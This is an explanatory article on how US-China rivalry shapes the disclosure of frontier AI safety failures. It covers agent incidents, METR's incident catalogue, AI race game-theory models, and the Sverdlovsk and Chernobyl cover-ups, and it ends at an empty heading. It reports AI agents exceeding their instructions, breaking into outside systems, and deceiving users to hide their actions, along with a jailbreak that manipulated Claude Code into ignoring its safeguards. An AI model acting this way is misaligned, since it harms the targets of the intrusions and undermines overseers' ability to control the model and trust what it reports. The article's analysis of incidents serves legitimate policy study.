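# Geopolitical rivalry and the disclosure of frontier AI safety failures

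## What counts as a safety failure, and who can disclose it

A safety failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something its developer did not intend or allow, or lacks a safeguard it should have had. Disclosure means telling people outside the developer about the failure, whether victims, regulators, another government or the public. The strongest AI systems come from the United States and China, whose governments treat each other as rivals in the technology. A developer in either country that publishes a failure therefore also informs the rival government.

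### The systems

Frontier models are among the most generally capable AI models built so far. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) build the leading ones, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents at AI companies could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or stealth.

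Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that should have no route to outside systems. Some tests measure hacking ability, so the tester asks the agent to attack practice targets and may switch off the filters that normally make it refuse. A gap in the sandbox is especially dangerous during these tests because the agent is already trying to break into computers.

Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model, then run and test it without the developer's consent. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains, while the strongest American models stay on their owners' servers. An American laboratory can therefore test a Chinese model for as long as it likes and publish what it finds. But open weights do not reveal what happened inside the Chinese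 company during training. In both countries, outsiders depend on the developer for that information.

### Three kinds of failure

The kind that has caused most alarm in 2026 is an agent overstepping its limits. One short record in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* listing, dated July 30, 2026, concerns Claude Opus 4.7, which compromised the production systems of a real company during a test of its hacking skills. An agent can also overstep without escaping from anything. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given its test agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Even so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some agents went beyond their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended. (The institute had also set up some of the prompts wrongly, so part of the fault lay with the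 testers.)

In other cases a safeguard is missing or fails. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking for help planning terrorist attacks. All four kept to their restrictions at first but eventually produced potentially harmful information, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI responded that the office had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models were safer. The failure was that a determined user could extract such information, though nobody outside the test was harmed and no system pursued a plan of its own.

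Lastly, an outsider can misuse a working system. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. According to the AI Incident Database, the group jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by manipulating it into ignoring its safeguards. The group then used it to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking into roughly 30 targets, before Anthropic detected and blocked the activity.

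The categories overlap, since a jailbreak is also a safeguard failure, but they are worth separating because disclosure puts the developer in a different position in each case. A company admits its own failure when it reports that its agent broke into someone else's network. If it reports that foreign spies abused its product, it is mostly accusing someone else, and its own government may well welcome the accusation.

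How much a developer has to report also depends on how "incident" is defined. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. An agent stopped before it causes harm would not count, although the paper notes that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a broader trigger. According to Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action by the model that the developer did not intend. Loss of control usually means something more serious, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats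 it as a matter of degree, with five warning levels starting from Level 0 for normal operation, and places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most careful public count, covers only overstepping. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

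METR drew 18 of the cases from its own tests of models that companies had shared with it, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that passed them on anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior. It had also found more than 100 dishonest solutions in its own evaluations, but included only the most interesting. The 44 cases are therefore a collection of examples, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

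The catalogue is also a poor guide to which developer has the worst agents. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes about new models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic dominates the public cases at least partly because it described its incidents in enough detail for them to be included. Ranking developers by number of incidents would therefore favour those that disclose less. The companies that shared models with METR were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so all 44 incidents involve American developers, and the catalogue holds no evidence on whether Chinese agents behave better, worse or the same.

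Counts that use looser definitions are much higher. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government backing, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026 and more than 1,600 over the year to that point, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). It relies on people, mostly software developers, posting about their experiences on X, and its staff think it misses many incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the results were not public, and sources knew of no tangible harm from most of the incidents. These totals cannot be added together or compared because each uses different criteria for what to include.

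### How a failure becomes known

The developer can disclose a failure to the victim, which may be a foreign state, but it may do so late. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's national healthcare database. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government. Australia is an American ally, so geopolitical rivalry did not prevent OpenAI from telling it sooner.

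The developer can also tell its own government. After OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the disclosure. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke with OpenAI employees after the announcement. Warner wanted the government involved much sooner, and before the news broke he had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release.

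A developer can also disclose a failure to the public. OpenAI did so on July 21 and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, according to the chronology in *For the General Counsel*, a briefing for company lawyers by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On September 16 OpenAI promised to report and investigate "misalignment", its word for AI actions that go against human intentions, and it disclosed six instances of concerning behavior in the same period. Public statements reach customers, regulators and foreign governments at the same time, and the company chooses the wording.

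Outside researchers sometimes disclose a failure before the company does. In September, after an independent investigation, the research lab Transluce reported that what appeared to be OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interacted with that site and other government sites in ways it had not anticipated, but said that none of the episodes was a breach. Researchers who need access to a company's internal models have less freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the study for which it first assembled its incidents, states that any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and could redact what it had shared. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it judged not solid or relevant enough, and acknowledged that its need for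 good relations with the companies had affected its choices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* warns that under newer plans to place outside evaluators inside the two companies, the companies would still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

Testers in the rival country can also publish a failure. Open weights make this easy, and so far it has mostly been Americans testing Chinese models. Their findings may be sound, but the developer doesn't control the timing or tone, and readers in its home country have an obvious reason to doubt the testers' motives.

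Finally, one government can disclose a safety failure to another. In September 2026 the United States proposed to China that they set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents that could threaten national security.

All of these routes depend on somebody noticing the failure and deciding to disclose it. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers do not know the full scale of agent incidents because many may never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

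### What a government can do with a rival's failure

A government that learns of a safety failure in a rival country has roughly seven options.

- Say nothing. Silence leaves no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell how often governments choose it.
- Protect its own systems, for instance by searching its networks for similar intrusions, warning domestic companies, or keeping the rival's model out of government offices.
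- Use the failure as propaganda. The story may be true, exaggerated or torn from its context; what makes it propaganda is the purpose of discrediting the rival.
- Restrict or sanction the firm, by banning its products or cutting off its supplies. Washington already limits China's access to advanced chips and has the machinery in place.
- Sabotage the project, in order to stop a dangerous system or simply to slow a competitor.
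- Offer help, such as technical advice or a warning about a flaw. Advice that makes a rival's model safer may also make it more useful.
- Negotiate, and treat the failure as a reason to agree on rules or warnings.

A government can accuse a rival's AI firms of wrongdoing and still propose to notify that rival of AI incidents. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China called the charge "groundless". Twelve days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes both moves. The accusation concerned copying,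 not a safety failure, but an alert system would have to cover failures at the accused firms, among others.

A developer deciding whether to disclose a failure has to guess which of these responses will follow. A report that helps a foreign ministry fix a vulnerability in its network can also give the ministry grounds for banning the company.

### Where the two countries stand

The United States leads China by somewhat more than half a year, according to most estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese firm Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from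 six to seven months earlier. These figures rest on public releases, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the American lead. It also estimates that American companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese labs.

Other figures make the race look nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures measure differences in scores rather than delays in months, and where the best models all score near the top of a test, a delay of half a year may amount to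 a few points. On at least one scale, the scores are much further apart. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, after a change of method that somewhat weakened the Chinese models' relative position.

According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it is concerned about safety but opposes measures that might keep China from closing the gap with the United States. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told the two reporters that China sees the main problem as Washington's "zero sum" mindset, meaning the American wish to widen the gap. To a government with that view, a safety rule proposed by the leading country can look like a way to stay ahead.

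American fears are about what China would do with the lead. *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", in an essay that also called for a slowdown on safety grounds. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". It is much less clear how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes putting that question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, and none of them had a clear answer.

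## How race models treat information about a rival

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, is one way to study how large a lead must be for the leader to be cautious without losing it. Since 2013 researchers have built small models of races toward a powerful and dangerous technology, and several of them compare rivals who know a lot about each other with rivals who know little. The best-known result is that knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous, but in later models this holds only under some conditions. Most of them also concern knowledge of a rival's capability, which is only part of what a safety failure reveals.

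### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

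Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To win, the follower must choose a level just below s − D. Its system then works with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's system works with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

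s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader sets its safety level at D/e, because a higher level would give the follower a reason to undercut it and a lower level would add risk for no gain. If D/e is greater than 1, the leader sets the level at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. If the leader chose a level of 0.8 in the second case, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5. Its expected payoff would also be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 for standing aside. When the leader chooses 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to undercut the leader.

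In this version, the more capable team always wins, and the danger comes entirely from the precautions it drops to stay ahead. Qian's contacts in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. In the model, the leader can maintain complete safety once D is at least as large as e, so a more bitter rivalry requires a bigger lead.

### Why knowledge can add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. In another, each team knows only its own. In the last, every team knows every capability. The model draws each capability at random from the range 0 to μ, so a large μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

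| Enmity and range | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because a weak team then doesn't know that it needs to gamble. When both teams know everything, the danger is in close races, because D is small.

The paper's abstract presents this as a general rule that more knowledge means more danger. In the second row, however, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper, and suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when enmity and μ are both low and to keep it secret when either is higher. Real developers always know something about their own abilities, so the last two columns matter most in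 practice, and there knowing more about a rival can make teams either safer or less safe.

The model makes strong assumptions: the team with the highest score always wins, teams choose only once, only the winner's precautions matter, and all teams feel the same enmity. The most important assumption for disclosure is that everybody already knows exactly how risky each safety level is. A team can therefore learn that its rival is stronger than it thought, but not that the technology is more dangerous.

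### Luck, and laggards who gamble

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, but the higher score no longer guarantees victory. The first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how "decisive" the race is. At m = 1 a state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time. At m = 6 it wins 86 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into Armstrong's.

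In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, and a state that can see it is far behind competes less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on or in novel fields, and more decisive near the end. They admit that m is hard to measure, but suggest that people who confidently expect rapid progress probably believe it is high. By that test, David Sacks, who said that "every month counts", believes that the AI race is decisive.

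They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the two countries were close in the race, and the United States sped up its own program and put a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. In the case of the missile gap, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted about them, and the United States quickly built more of its own in response. By 1961 the Americans had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.

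Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that build-up. They may be right, but the true figure would have exposed the weakness that Khrushchev was hiding. They chose the cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it. All three concern knowledge of what a rival could build, and none involves an accident that a state could have disclosed.

In Armstrong's model, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that the opposite can be true when the race unfolds over time. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge at random. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely, which gives states a reason to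 wait.

A gap between competitors makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning. The laggard then gambles on a technology it barely understands, whereas it could get the same performance more safely if it caught up. If the laggard is too weak to win by gambling, or does not mind losing very much, it waits, and the gap makes the race safer. Information that helps a laggard advance can therefore raise the risk by turning a hopeless competitor into a capable one, or lower it by helping a capable one catch up. It is hard to say which case applies to China because estimates of its lag differ so much.

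### News about capability and news about danger

A report of a safety failure usually contains information about both capability and danger, which can have opposite effects on a rival's behavior. For example, if an agent escapes its sandbox and breaks into a company's network, readers learn that the developer has a system able to do this and that the developer could not contain it.

In Armstrong's model, news about capability changes D. Suppose that both sides believe the gap is 0.3, with e = 1, so that the risk is 70 percent. If a report shows that the follower is stronger than either thought and the gap is only 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the report shows instead that the leader is stronger and the gap is 0.5, the risk falls to 50 percent. It therefore matters whose failure it is. A Chinese incident that reveals unexpected skill makes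 the race look closer, while an American incident involving an unreleased model may make the American lead look wider. (In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a wider lead is no comfort if the laggard is hostile and still capable enough to gamble.)

News about danger can reduce risk by lowering e, the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes enmity as a comparison between a disaster and a rival's victory. As a ratio, e is a team's loss if its rival succeeds divided by its loss in a disaster, with both losses measured from its own success. If both sides come to believe that a disaster would be twice as bad, e falls by half. With D = 0.3, a fall in e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 70 to 40 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which expected safety rises or stays the same as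 the average loss from a disaster rises.

Suppose one report halves the apparent gap, from 0.3 to 0.15, and convinces both sides that a disaster would be twice as bad, so that e falls from 1 to 0.5. Then D/e is still 0.3 and the risk is still 70 percent. Whether disclosure makes rivals more careful therefore depends on which it changes more, their estimate of the gap or their estimate of the harm. A developer can influence this somewhat by explaining the cause of a failure and the resulting harm without revealing everything the model can do. This is harder when the failure is itself a feat of hacking, because describing the failure reveals the capability.

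News that a disaster is more likely may have less effect than news that it would be worse. Suppose both teams learn that precautions work only half as well as they believed, so that safety level s produces a working system with probability s/2. The follower now compares (s − D)/2 with s(1 − e)/2. The factor of 1/2 cancels, so the leader still chooses a safety level of D/e. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, neither team changes its behavior, and the risk of disaster rises from 70 to 85 percent.

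Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that even the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player deploys or waits. Tan models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both winner and loser. The loss from a catastrophe is part of the payoff from both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of an existential one, will not slow the race, because coming second remains just as bad.

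The models differ on whether one side's restraint lowers the total chance of disaster. In Armstrong's model, a follower that undercuts the leader on safety makes a disaster more likely, so it has to consider how bad the disaster would be. In Tan's model, a player that waits faces the same ruin from a rival that is already pressing ahead, so waiting doesn't protect it. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, likewise suggests that adding cumulative shared risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

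Tan's result seems too strong as a general forecast. It holds only if second place is worth almost nothing and the rival keeps going whatever happens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the contest as a "trust dilemma", in which both sides do better by cooperating if each can trust the other. News of danger can help in such a situation, but it doesn't make the two sides trust each other.

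The model by Stafford and colleagues gives a sense of how high the risk of disaster must be before rival states hold back. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the researchers vary the risk that comes with each deployment of the most capable version a state can deploy. Below about 17 percent, both states always deploy that version. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds off. Above 20 percent, the leader holds off as well, and even if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker, safer version. The states in the model know the true risk, but people act on the risk they believe in, so a failure that raised both governments' estimates from 15 to 25 percent should make them more cautious. Warnings work least well between bitter rivals. At an enmity of 0.6, the risk has to be higher before the states hold back, and the leader keeps deploying the weaker version even when the risk is near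 the top of the range.

Because of the same thresholds, a partial technical fix that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent would lead both states to deploy versions they had been holding back, which could raise the overall chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially. But where enmity is so high that states would deploy anyway, safer technology reduces the shared risk.

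Readers of an incident report may also decide that the rival is careless but that the technology would be safe enough in their own hands, which can lead them to move faster. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state may deploy early to stop its rival from causing a disaster, as well as to win.

### When rivals can respond to what they learn

Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm picks a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

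The outcome depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a lasting slowdown. Between the cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by being the only one to change course. Above the upper cutoff, restraint is still stable but constant racing is not. In one of the paper's examples, where g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

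News of danger can therefore matter a great deal if it moves the rivals past a cutoff. But between the cutoffs, agreeing that the risk is high is not enough to make them slow down. In the same example, with the risk at 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down would leave it better off only if the rival slowed too.

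Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their internal models until release. A firm that secretly goes at full speed for a period L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. Between the cutoffs, firms continue to hold back only if L is short enough. Openness about capability makes the race safer in this model because a firm can see that its rival has cheated and respond. This is the reverse of Armstrong's main result. The firm responds by racing again, rather than by sabotaging the rival's data centers as some other writers propose. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the period of concealment.

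Detecting a rival's decision to stop more quickly can make firms either more or less willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, the firms can end up racing forever, with disaster certain, even when both would have stopped if they could see each other's decisions immediately. But when a firm also suspects that its rival might never stop, fast detection gives it a reason to wait for proof that the rival has stopped first. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy an arrangement in which both stop immediately, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still.

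### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a "team" is a single firm or a single state, but the United States and China each have several leading developers, which compete at home as well as abroad. In Armstrong's model, adding competitors increases the risk when all teams have full information. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a related effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed and less into safety. Neither model includes both rival states and competing firms within them.

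Race models mostly leave out domestic politics. Emery-Xu and colleagues let democracies care more about avoiding disaster than autocracies do, and find that a democracy reduces its own precautions when it faces an autocracy that skimps on safety. But they still treat each state as a single decision-maker. In Washington, news of a Chinese failure could strengthen both people who want common rules and people who want to cut off Chinese firms, and a model with one decision-maker cannot show which group would prevail.

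Race models seldom let the rivals choose what to reveal, which is their most serious gap for the study of disclosure. In Armstrong's model and the one by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the modeler decides who knows what. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later work. Racing may also affect what rivals reveal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

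In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a leader can choose to share technical discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them. The leader offers knowledge that the laggard wants, whereas a developer that admits a safety failure may get nothing in return.

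## Accidents between rivals before AI: Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and Covid-19

Long before AI, states had to decide whether to admit dangerous failures to their rivals. Three cases show how they behaved: an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and the dispute over the origin of Covid-19. The first two were certainly accidents, but an accident is only one possible explanation for the origin of Covid-19.

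### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock. People can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, most dangerously, breathing in the spores. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and run the machines for several hours without replacing it.

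The Soviet authorities knew within days that they were dealing with anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the first illness to April 4 and the laboratory confirmation to April 11. Newspapers and posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and local medical officials later said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. Moscow had signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, so an honest account would have exposed an illegal weapons program as well as an accident.

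The US government learned of the outbreak about six months late. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet emigrants reported a germ accident, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. American analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. By March 1980 most US agencies saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980). The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production. The committee also counted Soviet silence as a clue, since the authorities usually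 announced natural epidemics.

The American ambassador raised the matter privately in Moscow on March 17, 1980, and a State Department spokesman discussed it with reporters the next day. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) records the Soviet reply of March 20. Moscow blamed an "ordinary outbreak" and badly inspected meat, and accused Washington of trying to discredit the weapons convention while its members were meeting in Geneva. The Soviet official who delivered the reply also complained that the ambassador's private remarks had reached the press within 24 hours. Britain was more guarded in public than the United States. In April a minister, Douglas Hurd, told Parliament that some features of the reports "remain puzzling" and backed American efforts to get an explanation (Hansard, 1980).

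The American charge was right on its main point but wrong about much else. Early reports described an explosion and around a thousand deaths. The CIA believed that soldiers had run the response almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues later found that the soldiers had taken little or no part in the public health measures. The Reagan administration also presented Sverdlovsk alongside a claim that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found that claim to be unsubstantiated.

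These weaknesses helped the Soviet account remain credible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American account. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present the Soviet account in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to contaminated meat. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

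The admission came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was correct, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. Meselson was then able to take a team to the city, and the team's findings changed his mind.

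The team mapped 66 patients whose homes and workplaces it knew. Sixty had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five of the patients came from elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes in the strip that began on April 2. April 2 was also the only day between the start of those classes and the first illness when the wind blew along the line. Contaminated meat could not explain this pattern, and autopsy material also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

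At least 66 people died. The official compensation list has 68 names, but Meselson and colleagues removed three for lack of evidence of anthrax and added one unidentified man. Witnesses put the toll at about 105, but hospital records are missing, so a final count is impossible. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues reconstructed the bacterium's genome from the tissue of two victims and found an ordinary wild strain with no sign of genetic engineering.

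Even after Yeltsin's admission, a senior Russian general responsible for biological defense denied in a 1998 interview that the facility had caused the outbreak. He suggested that somebody had staged it to compromise the institute.

### Chernobyl, 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighboring city of Pripyat the next day but did not tell the wider public or foreign governments.

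Sweden learned of the accident on the morning of April 28, when radiation alarms went off as workers were leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant. Managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated most of the staff. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what followed. The radiation institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. At 12:15 p.m. it heard from Sweden's defense research institute, which ran a network of air samplers built to verify nuclear test bans. The mix of radioactive substances in the defense institute's Stockholm sample could only have come from a reactor accident. Weather data showed that the air had passed over the western Soviet Union, which ruled out every Swedish reactor. By about 1 p.m. the researchers had listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

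Sweden alerted its scientific attaché in Moscow and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no accident. According to Time magazine, the denials continued for six hours before a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m., more than two and a half days after the explosion. The statement confirmed that an accident had damaged a reactor but gave no radiation levels or advice to neighboring countries.

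The Soviet government declined an American offer of technical help but let an American bone-marrow specialist treat victims. Western media carried a report of 2,000 deaths, when the immediate toll was about 30. In a televised speech on May 14, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western governments and media of spreading lies about the accident. He also proposed an international system for early warning of nuclear accidents.

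The Soviet government then became considerably more open. In August its scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account of the accident, though they blamed the operators too much and the reactor's design too little. The government also became more willing to discuss Sverdlovsk, and that same month it invited Meselson to a detailed briefing. The briefing repeated the false story about meat, which shows that a government can release much more information without being any more truthful.

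### The notification convention

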